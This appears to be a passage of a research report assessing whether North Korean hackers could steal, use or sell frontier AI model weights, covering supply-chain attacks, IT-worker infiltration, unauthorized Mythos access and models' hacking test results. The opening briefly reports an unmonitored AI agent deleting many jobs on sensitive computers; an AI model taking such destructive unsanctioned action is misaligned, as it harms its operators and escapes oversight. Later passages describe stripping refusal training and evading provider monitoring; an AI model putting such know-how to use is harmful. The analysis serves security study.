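Outsiders cannot easily judge how well all this works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic lists ten controls and redacted caveats on six of them. It also describes an unmonitored AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic may monitor outgoing data more closely than AI agents, but copying a file deletes nothing, so a theft would not leave the kind of damage that exposed the agent.

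### The attack on the Axios library

On 31 March 2026, malware from a North Korean group ran inside one of OpenAI's automated processes. It arrived through Axios, a free software library that programs use to exchange data over the web. Developers download Axios more than 100 million times in a typical week. The hackers took over a maintainer's account and, for about three hours, distributed versions of Axios that also installed malware. This was a supply-chain attack, one that reaches victims by corrupting software they trust.

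Google security researchers Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, blame the attack on a group they call UNC1069, which steals for money and has been active since at least 2018. The malware was a new version of a program the group had used before, and someone had connected to the attackers' server through a VPN service the group had also used. This is fairly strong evidence, although Google published it on the day of the attack.

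OpenAI gave its own account ten days later in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), which does not mention North Korea. The malware ran in a process that signs the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. That process had access to the digital certificate that a Mac checks to confirm that a program comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI concluded from the order and timing of the steps in the process that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, but it decided to replace the certificate anyway. It found no evidence that the hackers had reached user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It blamed a mistake in how it had set up the process, which automatically fetched new software without waiting to see whether it was safe.

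The hackers could have used the certificate to make their own malware look like an OpenAI application. That would have suited a group that steals money, because a genuine certificate would make a tampered installer, like the one in the Binance theft, more convincing.

Nothing suggests that the hackers had singled out OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes it as one of many organisations affected, which is unsurprising given the library's popularity. The incident shows that North Korean hackers can get code running inside a leading AI company even without targeting it, though they would have had to get much further into OpenAI's systems to reach the weights.

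OpenAI sped up work on its defences after this attack, but a later supply-chain attack, through software called TanStack, also reached the company, and it had to replace its certificates again. The second incident is evidence of how exposed OpenAI is to such attacks, whoever carries them out.

### North Koreans looking for AI jobs

An employee has a login and does not have to break in. The North Korean IT worker who used a chatbot to get through an interview with an AI-focused organisation seemed to do well, according to 38 North. About 20 other companies showed interest in the worker on the same day, all for jobs in AI development.

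The case comes from an unpublished analysis that Michael Barnhart, the DTEX researcher, wrote in March 2025, so others cannot check it. It is also unclear whether the organisation was developing frontier models. Many companies that call themselves AI companies build products on other people's models and have no valuable weights of their own. The account also ends before any job offer.

38 North adds that some North Koreans look for work in AI, partly for the training, and that some have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property. A worker like that would be more dangerous to an AI company than one who only wants the salary.

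North Korean applicants are common. The news site Axios interviewed nine security officials for *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025). All nine said that every Fortune 500 company they had encountered had hired a North Korean IT worker by mistake. One security executive said a large client advertised a job and within 12 hours suspected that more than 90% of the applicants were North Korean. Google, which develops the Gemini models, has also seen North Koreans apply for its jobs.

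Fortune (2025) reported a smaller but firmer number from the security company CrowdStrike, which counted more than 320 companies that had hired such workers in 12 months, an increase of 220%. CrowdStrike can only count the cases it knows about, so the true number is probably higher. The claim about the Fortune 500 is based on the impressions of security professionals and covers only the companies they had dealt with.

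Getting hired would not by itself give a worker access to the weights. Most employees of a large company have none, and a remote worker cannot walk out of a data centre with a hard drive. The workers' skills are also uneven. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* argues that IT workers are less capable than the hacking units, citing the Munchables theft, in which the thieves could not launder the money and gave it back. It puts typical earnings at $3,500 to $10,000 a month. A worker who is caught stealing loses that income, which is a reason not to steal the employer's secrets.

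The greater danger may be an IT worker who lets professional hackers in. 38 North points out that the MSMT found that hackers and IT workers sometimes cooperate, but did not explain whether they do so regularly or only when a chance comes up. If they cooperate regularly, any North Korean on an AI company's payroll could give the Reconnaissance General Bureau's best units a way into the company's network.

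The hackers also target people who want to work in AI. CNN, in a report carried by ABC17 News, described a fake recruitment site that North Koreans had built to infect applicants' computers. One of the invented jobs was for a product manager working on Claude. Some applicants for a job like that already work at another AI company, and if they open the test on a work computer, as the Binance engineer did, the hackers get into that company's systems.

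### Outsiders using Claude Mythos

In the Mythos incident of April 2026, outsiders used a frontier model but did not get a copy of it, although people sometimes describe the incident as the theft of the model.

Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability and offered it only to selected organisations. On the day Anthropic announced this, a few members of a private online forum got access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) identified the forum as a Discord chat. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials. According to Recorded Future, the group guessed the model's online address from the names of earlier models.

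The group kept using Mythos regularly, though not for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said at the time that there was no evidence its own systems had been affected.

In August the company described what may be the same episode. Contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, the key gave access to Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had reached the weights. The dates fit Bloomberg's story, but the means of entry sounds somewhat different, so there may have been two incidents.

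Those 90 minutes show how using a model differs from stealing it. When the company cancelled the key, the outsiders kept only the answers the model had given them. If they had stolen a copy of the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using it.

Nobody has publicly blamed North Korea for the incident, and Recorded Future thinks the culprits may have been hobbyists. But it argues that North Korea has the strongest motive of any state to misuse a contractor's access in the same way, or to use false job applications and supply-chain attacks, because it would profit directly. North Koreans have tried to get jobs at AI companies, and a North Korean supply-chain attack has reached one, but nobody has publicly tied North Korea to the misuse of a contractor's access in an AI case. Recorded Future is mainly concerned that North Korea would use a better model for its own thefts,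 and access through a stolen login might be enough for that.

Contractors look like a weak point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a separate failure in the same August report. For eleven months, Anthropic's contractors used its models without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people were involved, and only the contractors' own firms had vetted them. Anthropic reviewed the stored conversations and found no sign of worrying misuse. A false identity would probably pass a contracting firm's vetting more easily than the checks on an Anthropic engineer, but a North Korean hired this way would again be able to use a model without getting its weights.

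No public report shows North Korea stealing model weights from any AI developer. This is only moderately reassuring, because a developer might not know about a theft or might choose not to disclose it.

### Which attackers the companies plan for

Anthropic's public documents set out which thieves it expects to stop. Its more capable models come under a set of protections called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's February report, these should protect the weights well against most criminal gangs, political hackers and companies spying on their rivals. It lists three kinds of attacker as out of scope:

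- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or through an insider;
- about ten other groups that have resources on the scale of a state and can exploit software flaws nobody else knows about;
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders in May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's change log, the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, sophisticated or not. A North Korean IT worker is an insider working for a state, so that wording excluded even a clumsy one. The February 2026 wording covers "unsophisticated insiders", which might include a North Korean who got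 the job for the salary and started looking around, but it still excludes one whom a state had sent to get the weights.

In August 2026, Anthropic still treated state attackers as out of scope and said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop them. The company has an obvious interest in saying that its rivals are no better, but not in admitting its own weakness. The admission also agrees with the outside estimate that the leading companies are at about SL3 on RAND's scale.

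Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its security recommendations on who might misuse a model. If a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, the policy is concerned with individuals and small teams, so it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control over the software that employees install. If a model could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon, it recommends roughly SL4, which is meant to stop most state-sponsored groups. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to it alone.

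The lower standard makes sense if small teams have to steal the model themselves, but not if a state might steal it and sell it to them. Anthropic does say in its policy that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible system of AI rules. North Korea would be an obvious candidate, but Anthropic makes that point about the more dangerous class of model.

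### Whether North Korea is above or below the line

One reason to think ASL-3 would stop North Korea is that its hackers usually send many people the same few kinds of bait and wait for someone to fall for it. CryptoCore's approaches to more than 1,200 employees, the attack on the Axios library and the mass job applications all fit this pattern. It works well against exchanges because there are hundreds of them and one careless employee is enough. But very few companies have frontier weights, and Anthropic designed its protections to resist such broad attacks. In the published accounts of Bybit and Binance, the hackers also got in by deceiving employees and stealing their credentials. Neither account describes them using the kind of unknown software flaw that Anthropic gives as a mark of the attackers it cannot stop.

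On the other hand, the same hackers can be much more selective when the prize is large enough. They spent five months on Binance and came back after losing their first foothold. If they did the same to Anthropic, they would be a state programme specifically targeting the company, which Anthropic says it cannot reliably stop. They would fit that description even without new software flaws, because Anthropic also mentions attacks through insiders. The MSMT's comparison with China and Russia also supports this view, though there is little public evidence for the comparison.

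Both descriptions are accurate, so the answer depends more on the operation than on the country. North Korea's everyday hacking would probably not get it a frontier model, but a long campaign by one of the Bureau's better units might, so the first premise is plausible if the regime is willing to pay for one. The chance of success is hard to estimate because there is no public case of these hackers copying terabytes out of a network built to prevent it. The Binance theft is good evidence that they could get inside an AI company and find the right people, but much weaker evidence that they could get the file out.

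According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, partly because developers keep adding computing sites whose security varies. It also expects stealing weights to become relatively more attractive as companies check their customers more carefully and make it harder to train a rival model on their models' answers.

AI is also making attackers more capable. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its September threat report that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that separated state-backed operations from individuals. If so, a North Korean team that could not have stolen frontier weights in 2024 may soon be able to, and so may criminals with no state behind them. If those criminals could steal the weights, people who want to use a model for mass killing would have other places to get one, and North Korea would matter less.

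## What North Korea would do with a stolen model itself

North Korean hackers already use publicly available chatbots and free models to write messages, fix code and impersonate people. Whether a stolen frontier model would help them enough to be worth stealing depends mainly on how far ahead of the free models it is and whether North Korea has computers that can run it.

### How North Korean hackers use AI now

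*Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2024), one of the first detailed accounts, describes how Kimsuky, the spying group, used language models to find experts on North Korea, draft deceptive emails, write simple scripts and understand a publicly known software flaw. The MSMT cites a similar OpenAI report from February 2025, in which North Koreans, some linked to CryptoCore, asked for help debugging code and for information about hacking tools and cryptocurrency. The MSMT also reports that CryptoCore and TraderTraitor have had ChatGPT accounts, and that TraderTraitor got accounts with the Chinese service DeepSeek in 2025.

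The hackers also use AI to fake pictures and voices. In July 2025 Kimsuky sent AI-generated images to a South Korean military-related organisation in an email attack, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025). 38 North noticed North Korean IT workers using more deepfakes from about the same time. Some workers alter their voices in interviews, sometimes to sound like women, and use noise-cancelling software to hide background noise.

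Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described North Korean IT workers who held jobs at large technology companies although they could not write basic code or professional English without Claude. Anthropic could read the workers' requests, so its report is good evidence of how much they relied on Claude, but it had to guess how they would have managed without it.

The hackers and workers in these accounts used ordinary accounts, sometimes under false names. A stolen model would have to offer them something more.

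### Kimsuky's own machines

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky had started running AI models on its own computers. Genians had spent months studying servers that the group uses to control infected machines. The group also used these servers to develop malware, manage stolen data and experiment with AI.

Genians found Ollama, GPT4All and Msty on the servers, three programs that let people run language models without sending their questions to an outside company. They are only software for running models, although The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* calls them models. Finding them therefore reveals little about how capable the group's AI is.

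The group had run the programs after downloading them. Ollama had created the pair of key files it makes when someone first starts it, and GPT4All had created the database it makes when a user connects it to a collection of documents. GPT4All can then look up relevant passages in those documents and have the model answer from them. Genians suggests that Kimsuky, which spies on other people's correspondence, could use this to find the valuable parts of what it steals.

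The operators had also collected software components for adding language models to their own programs, including versions that use graphics chips. They had frameworks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, as well as a program that turns recorded speech into text and a Korean tutorial for it. Many of the other files were introductory articles saved from Korean blogs. Genians concluded that the group was still learning how to add existing models to its tools, and found no sign that it had trained or modified a model. A thief may need to know how to modify a stolen model to remove its refusal training. But Kimsuky is a spying group, and the units that steal cryptocurrency may have better engineers.

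Genians reconstructed some of the operators' questions from logs of their typing. One operator wrote a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT. Another wrote a polite request to search some data thoroughly for wallet passwords, Gmail logins and website registrations, though Genians could not confirm that anyone sent it to an AI service. Operators also searched for where to find bitcoin users and how hackers use infected documents.

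These are fairly basic questions for a state hacking group. The operators also sent the Defender question to an American company that monitors for this kind of misuse. The Next Web describes the local programs as Kimsuky's way of avoiding such monitoring, but the operators evidently did not always try to avoid it.

Genians has good evidence that the users were North Korean. They kept North Korean spellings even when correcting what they had typed, and the logs listed the maker of one computer as "Arirang", a brand of North Korean phones and tablets. The attacks also shared a technique with an earlier Kimsuky campaign. However, as The Next Web notes, nobody outside Genians has been able to verify the findings, and the company ends its report by recommending its own security product. Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign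 that Kimsuky was moving from AI-written bait towards AI-assisted malware, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### Research Center 227

North Korea also seems to have set up an institution for this work. In March 2025 Korean news outlets reported that the Reconnaissance General Bureau had a new unit in Pyongyang, Research Center 227, to develop advanced hacking technology. Kim Jong Un had reportedly ordered it the month before. The MSMT repeats the report and also cites information from a member state. It relies partly on an article from Daily NK, a Seoul news site with sources inside North Korea, which reported that the centre would focus on hacking with AI.

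38 North says the centre is near universities that train hackers and AI specialists, and may combine their work with skills that IT workers pick up abroad. Little is known about what it has produced. If it exists as described, it would be an obvious place to send a stolen model, because its staff's job would be to put the model to use.

The regime has other uses for AI. Its earliest projects aimed to automate factories and farms, and more recently it has experimented with attack drones. 38 North expects it to use AI in domestic surveillance. A stolen language model would probably help more with writing software than with drones or cameras, so hacking is still the most likely reason to want one.

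### The productivity argument

Recorded Future argues that a productivity gain of 20 to 30% would be all North Korea needs from a better model, even if the model did nothing new. Robbing an exchange takes many hours of skilled work, from researching employees to laundering the money. If a model did part of that work, the same people could attempt more thefts. Recorded Future thinks a model could provide this gain by letting junior hackers do senior work and by cutting weeks from the planning.

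By a rough calculation, North Korea could find it worthwhile to steal a model for its own use. It stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024. If a model let its hackers do 20 to 30% more work, and the money they stole rose in proportion, the gain would be about $240 million to $360 million a year. RAND's budget limit for an OC4 operation is $10 million. At that cost, stealing a model would pay off even if one attempt in ten succeeded and the model was useful for only a year.

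The weak part of this calculation is estimating how much more money the hackers would make by doing more work. A few very large thefts bring in most of the income, and these depend on finding a rich target with a particular weakness. More attempts should produce more such finds, but nobody knows how many. Recorded Future does not explain where its 20 to 30% comes from, and it has a commercial reason to make the threat sound serious because it sells companies information about hackers. North Korean hackers also already have AI, and if free models have given them most of the gain, a stolen one would add only the rest.

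Stealing a model would mainly use up skilled hackers' time. TraderTraitor spent five months on Binance and took $6.3 billion, and it could hardly have earned as much from an AI company. But Binance was the world's largest exchange, so the next target will be smaller, which makes other uses of the hackers' time look better.

### What the best models can do

A model that could break into well-defended networks by itself would be worth much more than a 20% gain, and recent tests suggest that such models are close. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier test networks, and its builders had not planted a way in. Two OpenAI models broke through it without human help in every completed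 run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a specialist company. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed and tested theories about the network, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its test networks.

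OpenAI had switched off the cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results are a better guide to what a thief would get after removing the model's refusal training than to what an ordinary customer gets. The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether models could find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, respectively. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, Elite.

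OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its safety rules. Under those rules, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Constantin reports that AISI's results support this rating.

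A stolen model would help North Korea most in the middle of a theft, when hackers are moving through the victim's network. At Binance, they took at least nine days to get from one engineer's computer to the signing system. A model that can cross a hardened network in a day might shorten that stage or let a less experienced team attempt it. It would probably help less with the fake interviews that came first, because persuading a person takes time and ordinary chatbots already write convincing messages.

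If a stolen model could reliably find unknown software flaws, the hackers could also attack more targets. They would no longer depend on an employee opening a malicious file, so they could attack companies whose staff are careful, perhaps including other AI companies.

### Free models and false accounts

The best alternative to a stolen model is a free open-weight one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lower end of that range comes from short tasks that test a single skill, and the higher end from simulated attacks on whole networks, where AISI had fewer tests. In most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

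Safeguards on the free models barely hindered the testers. One of the models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost $1.19 with this model at its maker's prices, and about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison.

A stronger free model arrived soon afterwards. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and later released its weights, according to TechInformed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, on an older simulated network called The Last Ones. The network has weak defences and a deliberate way in, with 32 steps between the starting point and the goal.

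| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete successes, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models when Kimi K3 came out | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

Kimi K3 did about as well as a closed model from five months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate of the lag. But it was much worse at the most valuable skill, turning a known flaw in a web browser into full control of the program. It failed in all 41 attempts, while the best American models succeeded about 20 times.

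The lag may have grown since then. AISI warned that its July figure could not be used to predict whether free models would match the large improvements of April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came later still. For other work, the free models are closer to the frontier. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 typically matched or trailed the leading American models on the tests their makers use, though he suspected it was less reliable than its scores suggest. North Korean hackers who want help with emails, CVs and ordinary code would gain little by stealing a better model.

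The other alternative is an account with an AI company, which would give North Korea a frontier model without having to steal it or own any chips. North Korea has plenty of people who are good at opening accounts under false names. But the company can monitor and ban its customers, which matters little for writing a cover letter and a great deal for attacking an exchange. North Korea would therefore have most reason to steal the weights of a model that is far better at hacking than the free ones and that its maker guards closely.

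Even that advantage would wear off as free models caught up. If they were four to seven months behind, a thief who began copying a model on its release day would have the better model for roughly three to six months, after nine days of copying and a month of setup. A thief could get further ahead by stealing a model during the period before its release, when OpenAI, for example, was already testing GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills.

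The stolen copy would also fall behind the closed models. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, after a year the newest models would handle tasks about six times as long as the stolen one could. Defenders would be using those newer models to find and fix flaws, so North Korea would have to use its copy quickly or steal a newer one.

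North Korean hackers have usually chosen software that is easy to get. According to 38 North, they often reuse free programs with small changes and buy stolen passwords on criminal markets. The MSMT found that Moonstone Sleet, which already had its own ransomware, began renting a Russian gang's ransomware in 2025. Given these habits, they would probably try the free model first.

### The computers it would need

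A frontier model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, and companies usually install eight of them in one server, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. A 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model would leave only 128 gigabytes for the memory it needs to answer questions.

The remaining 128 gigabytes have to hold the model's working memory, which keeps track of the text it has read and written. Each user or agent needs a share of this memory, and longer tasks need more. The same calculation for larger models gives the following.

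| Model | Size at one byte per parameter | Chips for the weights alone | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 3 |
| Three trillion parameters | 3 terabytes | 22 | 3 |

The table includes Kimi K3 because the best free models are large too. North Korea would need much the same equipment for a free model of that size as for a stolen one. A shortage of chips is therefore a reason to use small models or other people's servers, but not to prefer a large free model to a stolen one.

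Someone with fewer chips can store each parameter in half a byte, which halves the memory needed and usually makes the model somewhat worse. A model can also run without AI chips. In early 2025 a hobbyist ran DeepSeek's R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, in the ordinary memory of a computer that cost about $6,000. The computer produced six to eight tokens, or pieces of words, per second. That is fast enough for a chat, but AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one simulated attack. A computer ten times as fast would need more than two weeks to process that many.

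North Korea would therefore want a few proper servers for serious hacking. It could afford them. A server with eight such chips cost roughly $300,000 in 2025, so three would cost less than a thousandth of what the Binance thieves took. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four or five electric kettles, and even North Korea's unreliable grid could supply that to a high-priority building.

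North Korea cannot buy the servers legally. UN Security Council Resolution 2397, from December 2017, bans supplying the country with practically all machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, and American export rules separately restrict advanced chips. Little is publicly known about how many such chips have reached the country anyway. Genians found software for Nvidia graphics chips on Kimsuky's servers, which suggests that the operators hoped to use some. It does not show that they had any, and ordinary gaming cards would have been enough for what they were learning to do.

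China is the more likely place to run a stolen model. It has large numbers of suitable chips, and the MSMT found that North Korea's IT workers and money launderers depend heavily on Chinese infrastructure, banks and middlemen. A front company there could rent or buy servers, and the hackers could use the model from Pyongyang over the internet, since questions and answers use very little bandwidth. Someone could carry the weights across the border on a few hard drives.

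Russia is another possibility. It has grown much closer to Pyongyang since 2022, and according to the MSMT, North Korea planned to send 40,000 workers there, including teams of IT workers. But Western sanctions have made advanced chips scarce in Russia too, and its own companies and army want them. North Korean hackers have also used rented servers in Europe, including the Netherlands, for attacks and laundering.

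The owner of rented computers might find the stolen model, recognise it and copy it, a risk that matters more here than in ordinary hacking. A Chinese company or intelligence agency that got a frontier model this way would have little reason to tell anyone. North Korea could avoid this risk by keeping its own servers at home. Smuggling in three servers is a modest task for a country that has imported missile and nuclear weapons parts under sanctions for many years.

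So the chips would slow North Korea down but not stop it. The second premise is plausible for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which is much better at hacking than any free model, but doubtful for one only somewhat better than Kimi K3. Genians' findings suggest that at least one group is not yet ready to make good use of either kind of model.

### The state as a mass killer

North Korea could also use a stolen model itself to kill large numbers of people. It has resources that a terrorist group lacks, including laboratories, trained scientists and time.

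North Korea already has chemical weapons, and it has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them. South Korea's defence ministry has for years estimated the stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes, though the figure is uncertain because outsiders cannot inspect it. There is little doubt that North Korea can obtain nerve agents. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents, on the face of Kim Jong Un's half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died on the way to hospital.

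The women said they thought they were taking part in a television prank, and both were free by May 2019. Malaysian police named several North Korean suspects, four of whom had left the country on the day of the killing. The United States formally blamed the North Korean government in 2018 and added sanctions. Pyongyang denied responsibility. The regime was apparently willing to use a banned weapon in a crowded public building abroad, and it received only mild punishment.

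The biological programme is much less certain. North Korea joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987, but the US State Department believes it has an offensive programme in breach of the treaty. Public evidence is thin and often ambiguous. In 2015 state media showed Kim Jong Un visiting a factory that makes a bacterial pesticide. The arms-control researcher Melissa Hanham pointed out that the factory's equipment could also produce anthrax, but the same is true of many pesticide factories.

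A frontier model would probably add little to North Korea's chemical weapons programme, since the country has had decades to learn how to make these weapons. It might help more with biological weapons, because a country cut off from foreign laboratories could lack experience that a very capable model could partly replace. A state laboratory would be the kind of well-funded team that Anthropic's safety policy treats as the more serious danger.

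A state can also do great harm without meaning to. WannaCry, the North Korean ransomware of 2017, infected more than 300,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to the MSMT. Nothing suggests that its makers wanted to close British hospitals. If a hacking group with that record had a model that could find unknown software flaws by itself, the group might release something it could not control.

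North Korea would have reasons not to use a stolen model for deliberate mass killing. It has had chemical weapons for decades and has not used them in war, probably because an attack on South Korea could bring a response that ended the regime. A disease would be harder to trace than shells or missiles, but it could easily spread back to North Korea, which has a weak health system and closed its borders for more than three years because of COVID-19.

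The same fear may do less to prevent a sale. If a customer killed thousands of people with help from a stolen model, investigators would have to discover that the killers had used a model, then identify which one, and then find out who had supplied it. North Korea would have been paid in advance, and it might reasonably expect investigators to fail at one of those steps.

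## How stolen weights could be turned into money

The third premise is that North Korea would sell stolen weights or rent out access to them. Its past dealings in stolen data are the nearest precedent.

### Ransoms and data sales

Two North Korean groups, Andariel and Moonstone Sleet, have demanded ransoms. Andariel at first used its own ransomware, Maui and H0lyGh0st, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hacking machine is bigger than Lazarus* (2026). American prosecutors have charged one alleged member, Rim Jong Hyok, whom the MSMT links to six ransomware incidents in the United States and South Korea between May 2021 and March 2023. The group spent the ransoms on rented servers, which it used to steal data from NASA, the US Air Force, a Chinese energy company and defence companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea.

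Moonstone Sleet has also demanded money for data alone. In 2024 it stole proprietary information from an American aerospace company and asked for 100 bitcoin to return it. That was worth between about $4 million and $11 million, depending on the month. The MSMT does not mention a payment. The hackers could have kept a copy even if they had returned the data.

Andariel and Moonstone Sleet have both since turned to other criminals' ransomware. Between May and September 2024, Andariel broke into a victim's network to use ransomware from Play, a gang whose members probably speak Russian. Play does not offer its software openly, so the MSMT infers that the two groups worked together in some way. Moonstone Sleet rents ransomware from a gang called Qilin, and the victims have included an American healthcare provider.

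Symantec's *North Korean Lazarus Group Now Working With Medusa Ransomware* describes a third partnership. Medusa's operators let other criminals use their software in exchange for a percentage of the ransoms. North Korean attackers used it against a target in the Middle East and tried unsuccessfully to attack an American healthcare organisation. The attribution to North Korea is fairly strong because they used a tool that Symantec has seen only in North Korean operations, although the company could not tell which group was responsible.

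North Korean hackers can evidently find criminal partners, agree terms and share the proceeds. But in all three partnerships they were using someone else's product, and there is less evidence that they sell to criminals. The MSMT states that North Korea profits from selling data, access to networks and exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) on criminal forums. The one case it names is from 2024, when North Koreans offered stolen data to members of Stormous, a Russian-speaking ransomware group. The data came from NASA, an American company, the government of the United Arab Emirates, a Spanish healthcare group and an Austrian company that charters private jets. One of the sellers used an email address that private researchers and an MSMT member had linked to Moonstone Sleet's own ransomware.

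The MSMT calls this an attempt and gives no price, so the incident is evidence that the hackers were willing to sell, but not that anyone bought the data. It is still the best precedent for the third premise, because North Koreans offered an enemy government's data to a criminal group they did not control.

South Korean security agencies may have seen Lazarus supplying criminals more regularly. In July 2026 they warned that the group was sharing malicious code and control servers with ransomware criminals (Lasagabaster, 2026, *El grupo norcoreano Lazarus comparte herramientas con hackers de ransomware*). The agencies did not name the criminals or explain how far the cooperation went, so the warning adds little to the Stormous case.

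### Extortion by IT workers

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) warned that some North Korean IT workers, once discovered, were holding their employers' stolen data and code hostage until the companies paid. In some cases they published the code. They had also copied entire code repositories to their personal accounts, which the FBI notes is not unusual among software developers. An employer may therefore not notice the theft until the workers demand payment.

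The US Department of Justice charged fourteen North Koreans who worked for two companies, one in China and one in Russia, and earned at least $88 million in about six years. Superiors ordered some of them to bring in at least $10,000 a month, and in multiple cases they added to their pay by stealing source code or other sensitive information and threatening to leak it. A worker with a quota like that has a reason to make money from anything valuable they can access.

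IT workers might also sell stolen data for the hackers. Help Net Security's *North Korean IT workers are extorting employers, FBI warns* quotes earlier official guidance that they may "facilitate sales of data stolen by DPRK cyber actors", though the guidance does not describe a sale. The workers live abroad, speak to foreigners every day and know how to receive payments under false names.

### Secrets that North Korea keeps

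North Korea uses stolen defence secrets in its own weapons. The MSMT reports that a reconnaissance satellite North Korea launched in 2023 contained optical and rocket technology stolen from South Korea. North Korean engineers also saved time on submarine-launched missiles by using stolen South Korean "cold launch" technology, which pushes a missile out of its tube before the engine ignites. In May 2024 Andariel took weapons designs from several South Korean defence companies by breaking into the update server of a security program meant to prevent data leaks.

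The groups that steal money sometimes steal technology too. In December 2024 TraderTraitor broke into the Chinese drone maker DJI to get drone research, and about two months later it robbed Bybit. North Korea is evidently willing to have some of its best thieves spend time stealing technology, even from a friendly country.

A frontier model would be useful to North Korea's own hackers and attractive to criminals, so past behaviour does not show whether North Korea would keep it or sell it. It could do both, because it would still have the model after selling a copy. 38 North describes something similar among the IT workers who have permission to steal from AI companies. They take the technology, sometimes extort the employer, and then pass what they took to AI projects in North Korea.

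### Ransom from the developer

The most obvious buyer for a stolen model is the company that made it. The thief could easily prove the theft by sending a few thousand of the model's weights for the company to compare with its own copy. This sample would give the company nothing it didn't already have.

An AI company that paid a ransom for stolen weights would be buying a promise to delete them, and the thief could keep a copy without the company knowing. In ordinary ransomware cases, a victim who pays for a key soon finds out whether it unlocks the files. Some victims do pay for promises, however. The Play ransomware gang demands one payment for unlocking files and another for not publishing them.

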